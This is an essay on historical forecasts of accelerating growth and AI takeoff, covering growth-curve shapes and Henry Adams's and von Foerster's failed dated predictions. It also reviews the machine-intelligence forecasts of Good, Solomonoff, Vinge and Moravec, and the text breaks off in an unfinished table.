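# Historical takeoff forecasts and the "vertical spike" picture of technological development

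## The spike picture and how to read a growth curve

The spike picture is a view of history as a long flat line that turns almost vertical, either in the recent past or in the near future. The line plots some measure of human achievement, such as population, computing power or, often, gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world economy produces in a year. In the usual account, growth was very slow for millennia while people foraged, sped up when they began farming, and sped up again with industry. Many people who forecast rapid change from artificial intelligence (AI) treat that record as a precedent. They argue that growth could speed up again and that AI is a plausible cause. They call a shift from slow to much faster growth a takeoff.

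Nearly everyone agrees that output grows faster now than it did in the Middle Ages, but there is disagreement about how growth sped up. It may have accelerated smoothly all along, jumped between a few distinct rates, or changed once, permanently, around the Industrial Revolution. Each reading leads to different expectations for the coming decades, but all three look much alike on the kind of chart that made the spike picture famous.

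The Australian critic and science-fiction writer Damien Broderick named the picture in *The Spike*, a popular-science book he published in 1997 and revised in 2001. He wanted a catchier word for what the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge had called the technological Singularity, the point at which machines more intelligent than people make the future impossible to foresee. In the opening chapter, which the bookseller ValoreBooks reproduces, Broderick calls the spike "an upward jab on the chart of change". He writes that progress rose slowly for tens of thousands of years, turned sharply upward in recent centuries, and will go straight up at some time between 2030 and 2100.

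In support, Broderick offers the less extreme example of a quantity that doubles at regular intervals. Ten doublings multiply it about a thousandfold, and the step from 1,000 to 2,000 takes no longer than the step from one to two. But such a quantity grows at a constant percentage rate and never goes vertical, in 2030 or any other year. He seems to have partly recognized this. Writing to an internet mailing list in *Spike or Swell*, Broderick (1998) said that he did not expect the rupture to come overnight or even within a year, and that the Spike, like all horizons, "will recede as we approach it". Constant growth produces this effect on an ordinary chart, where the apparent wall stays the same distance ahead, whereas a curve that really goes vertical does so at a fixed date.

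### Three kinds of society

An older scheme underlies the chart. It divides history into agrarian society, industrial society and a third kind, which different writers have called technological, information or post-industrial society. The futurist Alvin Toffler (1980) gave the scheme its most popular form in *The Third Wave* and estimated how long each stage lasts. The agricultural wave took thousands of years, the industrial wave took three hundred, and the third would probably take a few decades. Toffler admitted that the division was gross and that one could chop the past into 12 or 38 or 157 pieces. This matters more than he acknowledged, because the shrinking intervals depend on where one cuts. The third interval was also a forecast, so only two had been observed. The Laboratorium blog post *Today's Usage Gripe* (2006), which complains about people who call any sudden growth "exponential",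 points out that with only a "before" and an "after", almost any function fits as well as any other.

The sociologist Daniel Bell had described the third stage earlier. In *Welcome to the post‐industrial society*, Bell (1976) identified the change as a shift in the source of innovation, from more or less random invention toward codified theoretical knowledge. The Los Angeles Times' *Why Daniel Bell Keeps Getting It Right* gives his test in terms of jobs: in a post-industrial society, most people neither grow food nor make things. Neither description is a claim about speed, and the arrival of a post-industrial society does not by itself put a third bend in the growth curve, because a country can move most of its workers from factories to offices while its output grows at the old rate or more slowly.

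The word "take-off" entered economic history with a more exact meaning. In *The Five Stages of Growth*, the economist Walt Rostow (1960) divided each country's history into five stages: a traditional society, a period in which the conditions for growth build up, the take-off, a long spread of modern technology through the whole economy, and mass consumption. The take-off is the decade or two in which "the old blocks and resistances to steady growth are finally overcome", and growth becomes the society's normal condition. Investment rises from around 5% of national income to 10% or more, and new industries expand quickly and reinvest their profits in new plant. Rostow dated Britain's take-off to the two decades after 1783, a claim that historians can test against English economic records.

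In *The Stages of Economic Growth*, Rostow (1959) argued that economic history is usefully seen as a sequence of stages and not merely as a continuum, because industries tend to grow fastest when they are young. Each one then slows, and the economy keeps its momentum only because new leading industries replace the old. In countries where railways led the take-off, the replacements were first coal and iron, then steel, chemicals and electricity. According to *Excerpts from The Spike* (Broderick, 2001), Vinge made the same argument about technologies in a 1995 talk: each one saturates, and another takes over. In Rostow's scheme, steady compound growth follows a take-off, so his curve bends once and never becomes vertical. AI forecasters who speak of a takeoff usually mean something outside Rostow's theory, a second bend in economies that have already had the first.

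### Three rival shapes

One equation covers most of the argument about shape:

g = s·y^B

Here y is output, g is its growth rate, s is a constant that sets the overall pace, and B, which determines the shape of the growth curve, measures how strongly the growth rate depends on the size of the economy.

If B = 0, the growth rate is s at every size, so the doubling time is fixed and growth is exponential, as in Broderick's example.

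If B is between 0 and 1, the percentage growth rate rises with output, but less than proportionally. At B = 0.5, output has to quadruple for the growth rate to double. At B = 1, the growth rate is proportional to output, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Growth is called superexponential if its percentage rate keeps rising. It is also hyperbolic if that rate rises as a power of output, as it does here for any B above zero. A hyperbolic curve reaches infinity at a finite date, called the finite-time singularity.

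The date is easy to derive. Output grows at rate g, so y^B grows at rate B·g, and therefore g itself grows at rate B·g. In symbols, dg/dt = B·g². Now look at 1/g in place of g. Its rate of change is −(1/g²)·dg/dt, which comes to exactly −B. So 1/g falls by the same amount, B, every year, and when it reaches zero the growth rate is infinite. The time left is

1/(B·g)

At 3% growth, roughly what the world economy has managed in recent decades, 1/g is about 33. With B = 1 the singularity is therefore about 33 years away. With B = 0.55, the value that the researcher David Roodman estimated from the long record of world output, it is about 61 years away. The same starting point gives these paths:

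| B | Next three doublings of output, in years | Years to the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23, 23, 23 | never |
| 0.55 | 19, 13, 9 | 61 |
| 1 | 17, 8, 4 | 33 |

The rows barely differ over the first decade. Output grows by about 35%, 39% or 43% in total, and anyone living through it would struggle to tell which row described their world. After twenty years the gap is plain, with growth still 3% a year in the first row but about 4.5% in the second and 7.5% in the third. Under the formula, nearly all of the acceleration comes near the end, because the time left is inversely proportional to the growth rate. Growth that starts at 3% a year reaches 30%, the level that forecasters call explosive, only when nine-tenths of the wait is over. In the middle row, that means more than half a century of fast but recognisable growth, followed by about six years in which the model breaks down, since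 nothing real becomes infinite. The singularity date is best read as the latest date by which some other process has to take over. The equation doesn't show whether that process is a plateau, a collapse or merely slower growth.

*Historical economic growth trends*, by the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, applies the equation to historical data. The group used the economist Bradford DeLong's estimates of world output, which he based on population figures and crude guesses at income per head. Growth rates in that series span five orders of magnitude, so B = 0, which means constant exponential growth, describes it poorly. When the world economy doubled in size, the amount added each year rose by a factor of between 2^1.5 and 2^1.75. Constant exponential growth would give a factor of 2^1, and B is the amount by which the exponent exceeds 1, so it lies between 0.5 and 0.75. At B = 0.5, an economy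 growing by 1% a year would reach infinite size in 200 years, which is the figure the group quotes.

The formula's predicted dates are less reassuring. Growth between about AD 1 and 500 implies a singularity between 1700 and 2000, growth between 500 and 1000 implies one around 2100, and growth between 1300 and 1950 implies one in the late twentieth century, when none occurred. AI Impacts found that growth fell well behind the long trend over the twentieth century and that the acceleration had reversed in the last fifty years of the data. This is a serious failure for a formula whose main output is a date, though it leaves open whether the trend has ended or only paused.

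The remaining rival, which the economist Robin Hanson calls a sequence of growth modes, has no smooth law. The economy grows at one roughly constant rate for a long time, then switches fairly quickly to a much faster constant rate. The three modes usually listed are foraging, farming and industry. Within a mode, B is effectively zero, and the curve gives no sign of the next switch. A one-time change around the Industrial Revolution is the shortest possible sequence of this kind, with two modes and no implication that a third will follow.

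Writers on the Singularity have often switched from one kind of growth curve to another without noticing. Broderick quotes Daniel Clemmensen, who held that progress is exponential between technological thresholds, that each threshold raises the rate, and that the last one will make the curve "hyper-exponential". This describes a series of exponential growth modes followed by a hyperbola. Clemmensen offered the mathematics only as an analogy, and history could support the exponential modes without supporting the hyperbola.

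### What the axis does to the curve

An economy that grew by exactly 2% a year for a thousand years would double every 35 years and end up about 400 million times as large as it began. On a chart with a linear axis, where equal heights stand for equal amounts, growth in the last 35 years would fill the upper half because the economy doubles in that time. Growth in the 35 years before that would fill the next quarter. About 230 years before the end, the curve would be at 1% of its final height, and everything earlier would look like a flat line along the bottom.

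Growth was 2% in year 10 and 2% in year 990, but the chart makes it look as if something extraordinary happened near the end. The spike would appear wherever the chart ended. If it stopped at year 600 and were stretched to fill the page, the last 35 years would again take up half the height. People in every century of this economy would see a long flat past and a steep recent rise.

A spike on a linear axis is therefore not evidence for or against acceleration, since exponential and hyperbolic growth both look like spikes when drawn this way. A logarithmic axis shows the difference. Equal heights on it stand for equal multiples, so the distance from 1 to 10 is the same as the distance from 10 to 100. The slope of the line is the growth rate, so an upward bend means that the growth rate in the data rose. Growth at a constant rate gives a straight line, however fast it is. A hyperbola curves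 upward along its whole length, and a series of growth modes gives straight segments joined at corners.

Growth in world output has sped up, and we can show this without historical data. If output had grown at 2% a year for the past thousand years, it would have started at one 400-millionth of today's level, about what twenty people produce at today's average income. The eleventh-century world was poor, but it produced far more than that. Average growth over the past millennium must therefore have been far below 2%, and since growth is at least 2% now, it rose at some point. This calculation doesn't show when it rose or in how many steps.

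Even a clear bend in a growth curve is open to dispute, because adding up countries can produce one. Rostow put the take-offs of France and the United States in the decades before 1860, Germany's in the third quarter of the nineteenth century, Japan's in the fourth, and those of India and China in the 1950s. Suppose that each country switched abruptly from almost no growth to a steady 2% a year. The world growth rate would rise gradually as more countries switched and as the early starters came to make up more of the total. For a century or more the world curve would look smoothly superexponential, with no corner, and then its growth rate would level off at 2%. A hyperbola fitted to the first part of that curve would predict infinite output at a finite date, even though no country ever grew faster than 2%.

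For that reason, it helps to plot growth against the size of the economy rather than against time. AI Impacts did this with the doubling time of the world economy. If one plots the growth rate instead, with both axes logarithmic, the equation g = s·y^B becomes a straight line with slope B. Constant growth appears as a horizontal line, and a series of growth modes appears as a staircase. The early data points are so few and uncertain that a sloped line and a staircase can be hard to tell apart.

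Logarithmic axes can also mislead. According to a book chapter on the publisher Macmillan's website, plotting computer speeds this way turns furious growth into a straight line and gives it a "comfortable illusion of predictability". The line shows only past growth, and the conditions that kept it straight may not last.

### Jumps in level and jumps in rate

The word "discontinuity", meaning a change that is large compared with the earlier trend, covers two different events. Suppose an invention immediately raises an economy's output by 50%, and the economy grows at 2% a year both before and after. On a logarithmic axis, the line steps up and continues parallel to its old course. The gain is permanent and worth about twenty years of ordinary growth, but it stays at 50%. Now suppose an identical economy's growth rate rises from 2% to 3% instead. Its line gets steeper, with no step. After ten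 years its output is only about 10% above its old path. It passes the first economy after about 42 years, and after a century its output is more than two and a half times what it would have been, compared with one and a half times for the first economy.

Takeoff forecasts are claims about the growth rate. If AI made every office twice as productive and then improved no further, output would rise to a much higher level, but this would not be a takeoff in this sense. If a 50% gain in output were spread over ten years, measured growth would run at about 6% for the decade, three times the usual pace, before dropping back to 2%. An economist halfway through that decade could not tell from the growth figures alone whether the jump was in the level of output or in its growth rate.

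The prime-number records that Broderick used to illustrate accelerating computer power have the same ambiguity. The largest known prime had 79 digits in 1951 and 378,632 in 1996. Broderick noted that the curve was extremely steep on ordinary graph paper and remarkably straight on a logarithmic plot, and concluded that the trend was speeding up. But a straight line on a logarithmic plot means a steady growth rate, in this case a doubling of the number of digits about every 3.7 years. The last few records did grow faster. By June 1999 the largest known prime had more than two million digits, over five times as many as in 1996. In the meantime, however, the Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search had begun to pool volunteers' computers. Pooling could have caused a single large jump, after which records would return to their old pace, or it could have started a lasting faster trend. Three years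 of records were too few to tell which.

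## Forecasts by Henry Adams and Heinz von Foerster

Before anyone forecast a takeoff driven by machines, two writers predicted when an accelerating trend would end. In 1909 the American historian Henry Adams calculated that human thought might reach the limit of its possibilities in 1921. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students calculated that the world's population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Neither has happened. Adams had almost no data, so his failure mostly shows how easily a formula can produce a date. Von Foerster had nineteen centuries of population estimates, and his formula stayed fairly close to the actual population for more than thirty years after he published it.

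### Adams and the doubling of coal power

Adams wanted a measure of progress and chose coal. In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his memoir *The Education of Henry Adams*, he wrote that the power people got from the world's coal had doubled roughly every ten years between 1840 and 1900. Six doublings multiply the total by 64, but Adams estimated that people had also become three or four times better at getting power out of each ton. The tonnage itself therefore had to grow only 16 to 21 times, doubling every 14 or 15 years. As a check, he started with the 30,000 horsepower of an ocean steamer in 1905 and halved it for every ten years he went back. Seven halvings gave him 234 horsepower for 1835, which he judged close enough.

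A quantity that doubles every ten years grows at a constant rate, about 7% a year, despite the chapter's title. The acceleration in Adams's account came from the centuries before coal, for which he had no figures. He suggested a doubling time of fifty or perhaps twenty-five years for the eighteenth century, and remarked that the choice mattered little until people admitted the acceleration. He carried the same rate back to 1400, before which he thought progress was too slow to measure. In his favorite formula, the force of each century was the square of the force of the century before, but he said that a formula for chemical explosions or the growth of vegetables would do as well.

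Even Adams's summary figure is higher than his assumptions imply. He wrote that the forces at society's disposal had grown a thousand times or more since 1800, which would take about ten doublings in a century. But he assumed ten-year doublings only as far back as 1820. With his slower rates for 1800 to 1820, the forces would have grown between 340 and 450 times.

Adams expected that if progress kept up its nineteenth-century pace, Americans alive in 2000 would know how to control "unlimited power". Another century of ten-year doublings would have multiplied the supply of power by about a thousand. World energy use grew roughly tenfold in the twentieth century, and gains in engine efficiency are too small to make up the difference. Adams had considered a slowdown. Two generations of thinkers, including the philosopher John Stuart Mill, had expected a stationary period to follow the burst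 of new power, but Adams believed that the discovery of radium had refuted them by showing that nature's supply of force was inexhaustible. He may have been right about that, but the size of the supply was a poor predictor of how fast people would use it.

### Adams's square roots

Five years later Adams set out a more ambitious scheme in *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, an essay he dated 1 January 1909. His brother Brooks published it after Henry's death in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (Adams, 1919). The word "phase" comes from the physical chemistry of Willard Gibbs, in which ice, water and steam are phases of one substance. Adams proposed that human thought also keeps one form for a long time and then changes abruptly, as water does when it boils. He tried to model its speed on a comet falling towards the sun, but gave this up because, by his reckoning, society had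 sped up a thousandfold in a century, far more than any comet does. He took a steeper rule from electricity, in which the average motion of each phase is the square of the motion in the phase before. His example was 6, 36, 1,296.

He then inverted the rule to get durations, so that each phase's length in years is the square root of the one before. The other durations all depend on the 300-year Mechanical Phase, which Adams began in 1600 with Galileo, Bacon and Descartes and ended in 1900, when radium and electromagnetism had upset the older physics. The Electric Phase that follows should last √300 years, which he gave as about seventeen and a half, and so end in 1917. The last phase, the Ethereal, is named after the ether, the invisible medium that physicists then thought carried light. It should last √17.5 years, a little over four, which would bring thought "to the limit of its possibilities"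 in 1921.

Adams also tried a Mechanical Phase that lasted a century longer. And he allowed that a physicist might close it much earlier, around 1870, when the dynamo came into use, though he didn't work out what would follow. The rule gives these results for all three choices:

| Mechanical Phase | Electric Phase | Ethereal Phase |
|---|---|---|
| 1600–1870 (270 years) | 16 years, to 1886 | 4 years, to 1890 |
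| 1600–1900 (300 years) | 17 years, to 1917 | 4 years, to 1921 |
| 1600–2000 (400 years) | 20 years, to 2020 | 4½ years, to about 2025 |

Adams's arithmetic is correct. He called the effect of the extra century on the last phase negligible. It barely changes the length of that phase, but it moves the end by more than a hundred years. If he had chosen 1870 as the boundary, his method would have had thought reaching the limit of its possibilities nineteen years before he wrote the essay. The date of 2025 looks better than it deserves because it falls in the middle of the AI boom, and a suitable choice of boundary would produce almost any other date.

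A worse problem with the rule is that the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so in months the Electric Phase lasts five years, the Ethereal Phase lasts about eight months, and the end comes in 1905. In decades, the end comes in 1978. The timing of a real process could not depend on the historian's choice of unit. Unlike a hyperbola, the sequence also never closes in on a date. If one keeps taking square roots after 1921, the next phase lasts two years, the one after it lasts 1.4, and the lengths settle towards one year each. Adams stopped at 1921 because he had run out of forms of thought. He wrote that thinking in terms of ether was only thought in terms of itself, or pure mathematics and metaphysics.

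Applied backwards, the rule makes the Religious Phase before 1600 last 300², or 90,000 years. This roughly fit Adams's belief that few anthropologists would put the passage from instinct to thought less than 100,000 years ago. But the phase of instinct would then have lasted 90,000², or 8.1 billion years, nearly twice the age of the Earth. The whole scheme depends on the length of one interval, and Adams chose both its start and end dates, much as Toffler later chose the lengths of his waves.

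It isn't clear how much of this Henry Adams believed. His brother Brooks wrote that Henry loved paradox and that he was never sure how far Henry believed his own paradoxes, but also that Henry was intensely serious about his philosophy in his last years. In the essay, Adams leaves the formula to physicists and invites them to try another if the facts don't fit. He also leaves open whether the last phase would be followed by a long stationary period like Mill's or a sudden release of cosmic forces. By 1921 physicists were abandoning the ether, and thought continued much as before.

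### The argument behind the doomsday equation

Von Foerster began with the biology of population growth. In ideal conditions, each individual adds the same number of offspring, so the population grows exponentially. In a limited space, each new individual makes life a little harder for the rest, so growth slows as numbers rise and the curve flattens into an S. Fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes grow roughly this way.

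Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, a five-page article in the journal *Science*, argued that people may behave in the opposite way because they communicate. Creatures that can't do so compete with one another in something close to a zero-sum game. People can form coalitions, and if these grow strong enough, the whole species in effect becomes one player in a game against nature. A bigger population then makes a more capable coalition, which reduces the dangers of the environment and improves living conditions. On this view the growth rate should rise with population:

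a = a₀·N^(1/k)

Here N is the number of people, a is the yearly growth rate, and a₀ and k are constants to be found from data. This is the equation g = s·y^B with people in place of output and 1/k in place of B, so the population goes to infinity at a finite date. If t₀ is that date, the solution is

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

where K sets the scale. The authors collected 24 estimates of world population from encyclopedias, almanacs and official yearbooks, running from the time of Christ almost to 1958, after discarding those that seemed to copy one another. They fitted the three constants by least squares, which means that they chose the values that made the squared errors as small as possible. They got K = 1.79 × 10¹¹, k = 0.990 and t₀ = 2026.87, with a typical error of about 7%.

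Because k is close to 1, the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to population, and each doubling takes half the remaining time. In 1960, with 67 years to go, the formula gave growth of 1.5% a year and a doubling in 34 years. The next doubling would take 17 years and the one after that about eight.

The date was partly a joke. The fraction 0.87 corresponds to mid-November, and two decimal places narrow the date to about four days. One of those days was November 13, von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026) for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. Cohen also pointed to the margin of error printed beside the date, five and a half years either way, which put the predicted date between 2021 and 2032.

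Even that range is too narrow, because it reflects only how precisely the data determine the constants if the equation is right. An interactive web page, *End of the world in 2026?*, lets readers change the constants, and a doomsday around 2100 with k = 1.17 also fits the data reasonably well. Population estimates for the distant past were uncertain too. The formula gives a world population of about 95 million at the time of Christ, roughly half or less of what later reconstructions usually give.

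Von Foerster and his coauthors wrote playfully that Charlemagne could have used the equation to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Extended backwards, the equation gives a population of 200,000 a million years ago and a lone "Adam" about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. More seriously, they claimed to be in a good position because they needed to extend their evidence by only 4%. That figure is correct in calendar years counted from the birth of Christ, but the population on the curve doubles about five times between then and 1958, and infinitely many times between 1958 and 2026.

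The data supported the coalition argument less than the good fit might suggest, because any process that makes the growth rate proportional to population produces the same curve. Von Foerster and his coauthors noted that the formula described the record adequately even without the reasoning that had led them to it.

### Joke, warning or forecast

In their *Science* article, von Foerster and his coauthors sided with the optimists of the time against pessimists who expected population to outrun food. They argued that technology had kept pace for over a hundred generations and would do so for at least three more. They expected their great-great-grandchildren to have enough to eat but to "be squeezed to death". They proposed a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", to hold population at a chosen level. In 1960 this meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family.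 They listed proposals such as legislation and heavy taxes on larger families. They also mentioned space travel, but regretted that nobody could give the travellers a permit to come back.

Readers weren't sure how seriously to take von Foerster's article. *Science* printed two batches of letters about it in 1961, which Umpleby lists in *Papers on World Population*. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, the historian Alan MacEachern (2026) uses von Foerster's archive to tell some of the story behind them. He recounts that von Foerster, who had trained as a magician before becoming a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves, defended the article with spirit and never publicly admitted that he was putting on an act. Once, the journal sent him a letter it planned to print, and he took it for an attack and wrote a withering reply. He learned at the last minute that the letter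 was a joke and had to revise his answer.

According to TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.*, von Foerster did not really believe that the human race would breed itself to infinity and was using the equation to get attention. The complex-systems researcher Luis Rocha, who received help from von Foerster early in his career, discussed the article with him. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026), he argues that the equation's larger point was that extrapolation fails in systems that adapt and regulate themselves.

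Von Foerster and his co-authors published their own answer in April 1962 as *"Projections" versus "Forecasts" in Human Population Studies*. Demographers use "projection" for a calculation of what follows from certain assumptions, and "forecast" for a claim about what will happen. The doomsday date is a projection, since the subtitle of the 1960 article makes it depend on population growing "as it has grown in the last two millenia". This defends the date but not all their other claims. They said they had considerable confidence that technology would keep pace with population, which is a forecast, and a fairly good one. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, credits them with correctly seeing that human ingenuity would keep the world mostly fed. They also expected, wrongly, that a peoplo-stat would be extraordinarily difficult to set up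 and that the gap between births and deaths would keep widening until someone did so.

### Ahead of the curve, then far below it

For decades the critics had little evidence against the formula. The table compares the formula's predictions with rounded United Nations estimates of the actual population; the percentages are calculated from the unrounded figures.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Actual against formula | Growth rate in the formula |
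|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 8% above | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 13% above | 1.9% |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 8% above | 2.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 11% below | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 70% below | 14% |

In July 1975 the mathematician James Serrin returned to the subject in *Science* with *Is "Doomsday" on Target?* Population was in fact ahead of the forecast. When the demographer Nathan Keyfitz (1977) wrote *Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050*, world population was passing 4 billion, a level the formula doesn't reach until 1980. Umpleby's *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*, also in *Science*, correctly reported in September 1987 that population was still ahead. A forecast that had looked absurd in 1960 had held up for 27 years, and its error was that it predicted too little growth.

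But the lead had been shrinking since the mid-1970s. World population growth peaked in the 1960s, just as the article came out, as Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*. The formula implied that the growth rate would keep rising and reach 2.5% a year by 1987, but the actual rate was about 1.8%. Population stayed above the curve only because it had grown so fast in earlier years.

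The two lines crossed around 1994, about halfway between publication and doomsday. MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation's accuracy began to falter in about 1993, which is right for population totals. But by then the population was growing about 1.5% a year, compared with 3% in the formula. Anyone comparing growth rates would have had good reason to doubt the equation by about 1980, but because a hyperbola rises late, the population totals would have shown nothing wrong until well into the 1990s.

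Later refits, including one published by the physicist Victor Yakovenko in 2025, had to account for the break. In 2010 the mathematician Brad Willms added the figures since 1960 and found that the data no longer supported the model. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, he replaced it with curves in which growth speeds up at first and the population then levels off at a maximum. These curves need five free constants, which is enough to fit a break once it has happened. Von Foerster's 24 estimates all predate the break, so they could not have been used to predict when it would come.

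People were having fewer children, for reasons that growth theory tries to explain. According to Shendruk, the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. That is about the cut the peoplo-stat was supposed to deliver, but it happened without any worldwide control mechanism. Cohen says in Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". That is a little harsh, since the article recommended smaller families, but it did treat family size as something for governments to control.

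A housewife in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, came closer in one of the few letters from the public that von Foerster kept. She had read about the article in *Time* and was facing an unwanted pregnancy in middle age. In November 1960 she wrote to him that if women could have only the children they wished for, overpopulation would soon take care of itself. MacEachern also found von Foerster's reply, in which he agreed wholeheartedly and promised to use what influence he had. But he never wrote about human population again after the controversy ended.

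The formula gave a world population of about 205 billion for 1 January 2026. On 13 November, its predicted doomsday, the population was about 8.3 billion, and many governments were worried about too few births. The equation had fitted nineteen centuries of records and then stayed within about 13% of the actual population for four more decades. It failed once larger populations stopped growing faster, and its fit to the earlier data could not have shown when that would happen.

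## Forecasts of a machine-driven takeoff from von Neumann to Kurzweil

Von Foerster's formula broke down because population growth stopped speeding up. Other forecasters, starting at about the same time, expected computers to take over the work of invention, including the invention of better computers, so their forecasts didn't depend on births. They mostly based their dates on the falling price of computing. Their predictions about hardware were the most accurate, and those about how soon society would change were the least. Some of their boldest predictions are for dates between 2029 and 2045.

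### The intelligence explosion

Histories of the idea usually begin with a conversation between John von Neumann, a mathematician and pioneer of the electronic computer, and his friend Stanislaw Ulam. In his obituary of von Neumann, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), Ulam wrote that they had discussed the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Ulam gave no date and mentioned no thinking machines, so the remark can't be scored as a forecast. Vinge, who later made the word "singularity" famous, said in a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry that von Neumann had meant something slightly different from his own idea, in which the essential cause was that technology would create something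 smarter than people.

The British statistician I. J. Good supplied that mechanism. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1964) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

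Good's argument shows that a machine that designs machines better than people do can produce an improved successor, but not that an explosion would follow. He didn't say how large the improvements would be or how long each would take. If the first redesign doubled the machine's ability, the second raised it by half, the third by a quarter and so on, ability would never reach five times its starting level. An explosion requires gains that shrink much more slowly, or not at all.

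Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. In a 1959 report quoted by Open Philanthropy (2016), he had guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½, or until some time between 1972 and 1989. Both forecasts were too early. He was also sure that large computers would run at a billion pulses a second by 1980. The Cray-1, one of the fastest machines of that time, ran at 80 million, and ordinary processors did not reach a billion until about 2000.

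Good's guesses about the machine's design were much better. He expected it to contain a very large artificial neural net, work on a huge number of things in parallel and handle ordinary language easily. It would learn from positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does, so its builders wouldn't have to solve every problem of meaning first. Apart from the tiny radio transmitters he suggested for connecting the artificial neurons, this is a fair outline of the AI systems of the 2020s. He also borrowed an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world and valued the machine's effect on society at a million times as much, though he was uncertain whether that effect would be positive or negative.

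### Solomonoff's equations

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff turned the feedback into equations. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined machines joining the community of computer scientists whose work makes computers cheaper. He wrote:

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

Here c is the size of the community, people and machines together, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is yearly spending on artificial computer scientists, scaled so that R = 1 would buy the equivalent of the whole human community in one year at the starting price. In the first equation, the community grows as fast as the money buys new members. In the second, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff set A at 0.173, which makes x double every four years if the community stays at its original size.

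Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives x in terms of c, and the first equation then becomes

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once c is large, the squared term dominates, and growth follows the hyperbola with B = 1. c becomes infinite after about 4.6 years for R = 1, 11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.5 years for R = 0.01, so cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long. With R = 0.1, the community takes a little over five years to double and nearly ten to grow tenfold, and it passes a hundred times its original size only about six weeks before c becomes infinite. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, and he claimed only a hundredfold increase.

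To estimate when this process would start, he guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines would cost $100 billion, but with prices halving every four years, they would cost about $100 million in 2025. At $10 million a year, the infinity point would come eleven years later, in about 2036.

Solomonoff was much less certain about when the software would be ready. He thought the critical bottleneck was a general theory of problem solving, which he expected to take between one and 50 years, more likely two to 25. Machines that could read almost any English text and work usefully on improving themselves might follow five or ten years later, and a machine near human ability in several fields a few years after that. His likelier range therefore puts human-level problem solving between the mid-1990s and the early 2020s. The late end of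 that range was close to correct for mathematics and programming, but the machines arrived without the general theory. Solomonoff had conceded that machines superficially like the ones he described might be built without it.

Solomonoff's hardware forecast was too cautious because prices fell faster than he assumed. His second equation contains the most important assumption, that doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress however much they have already discovered. If improvements get harder to find, the model may no longer reach infinity. In an afterthought to the paper, Solomonoff worried that he had instead underestimated progress. He suspected that one large machine would do far more science than the same computing power divided among separate minds, because its parts could share all their information.

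### Dates from the price of hardware

Vinge first wrote about the Singularity in a 1983 magazine column, where he said that we would "soon" create intelligences greater than our own (Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction). Ten years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come from AI, from computer networks that "wake up", from close links between people and computers, or from biology. The first three depended on hardware, and he based his forecast largely on hardware's steady improvement over the previous few decades.

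He argued for a fast takeoff by analogy. Animals usually adapt no faster than natural selection, but people can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran such simulations faster still would leave us as far behind as we have left the animals. The analogy makes a large jump in the speed of thinking plausible, but experiments, construction and persuasion also take time, and it doesn't show how much.

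Unusually, Vinge also described what he would expect to see if he was wrong. He said hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the design of ever more complex chips, but it didn't level off. The automation of higher and higher-level jobs, one of his signs of an approaching Singularity, is visible in the 2020s, but the mass technological unemployment he expected with it has not happened. In notes for a 2010 talk, *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010), he kept his original window, which has four years left.

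In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) estimated how much computing power a mind needs. He started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take about a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 100 trillion. As a check, Moravec rated Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, at about a thirtieth of that figure. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess.

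To find out when such power would be cheap, he plotted the computing that $1,000 could buy, using some 150 machines from 1900 to 1997. At the going rate, computers suitable for humanlike robots would appear in the 2020s. This was the latest of several estimates, whose history he gives in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004):

| Time of estimate | Operations per second to match the brain | Expected machine |
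|---|---|---|
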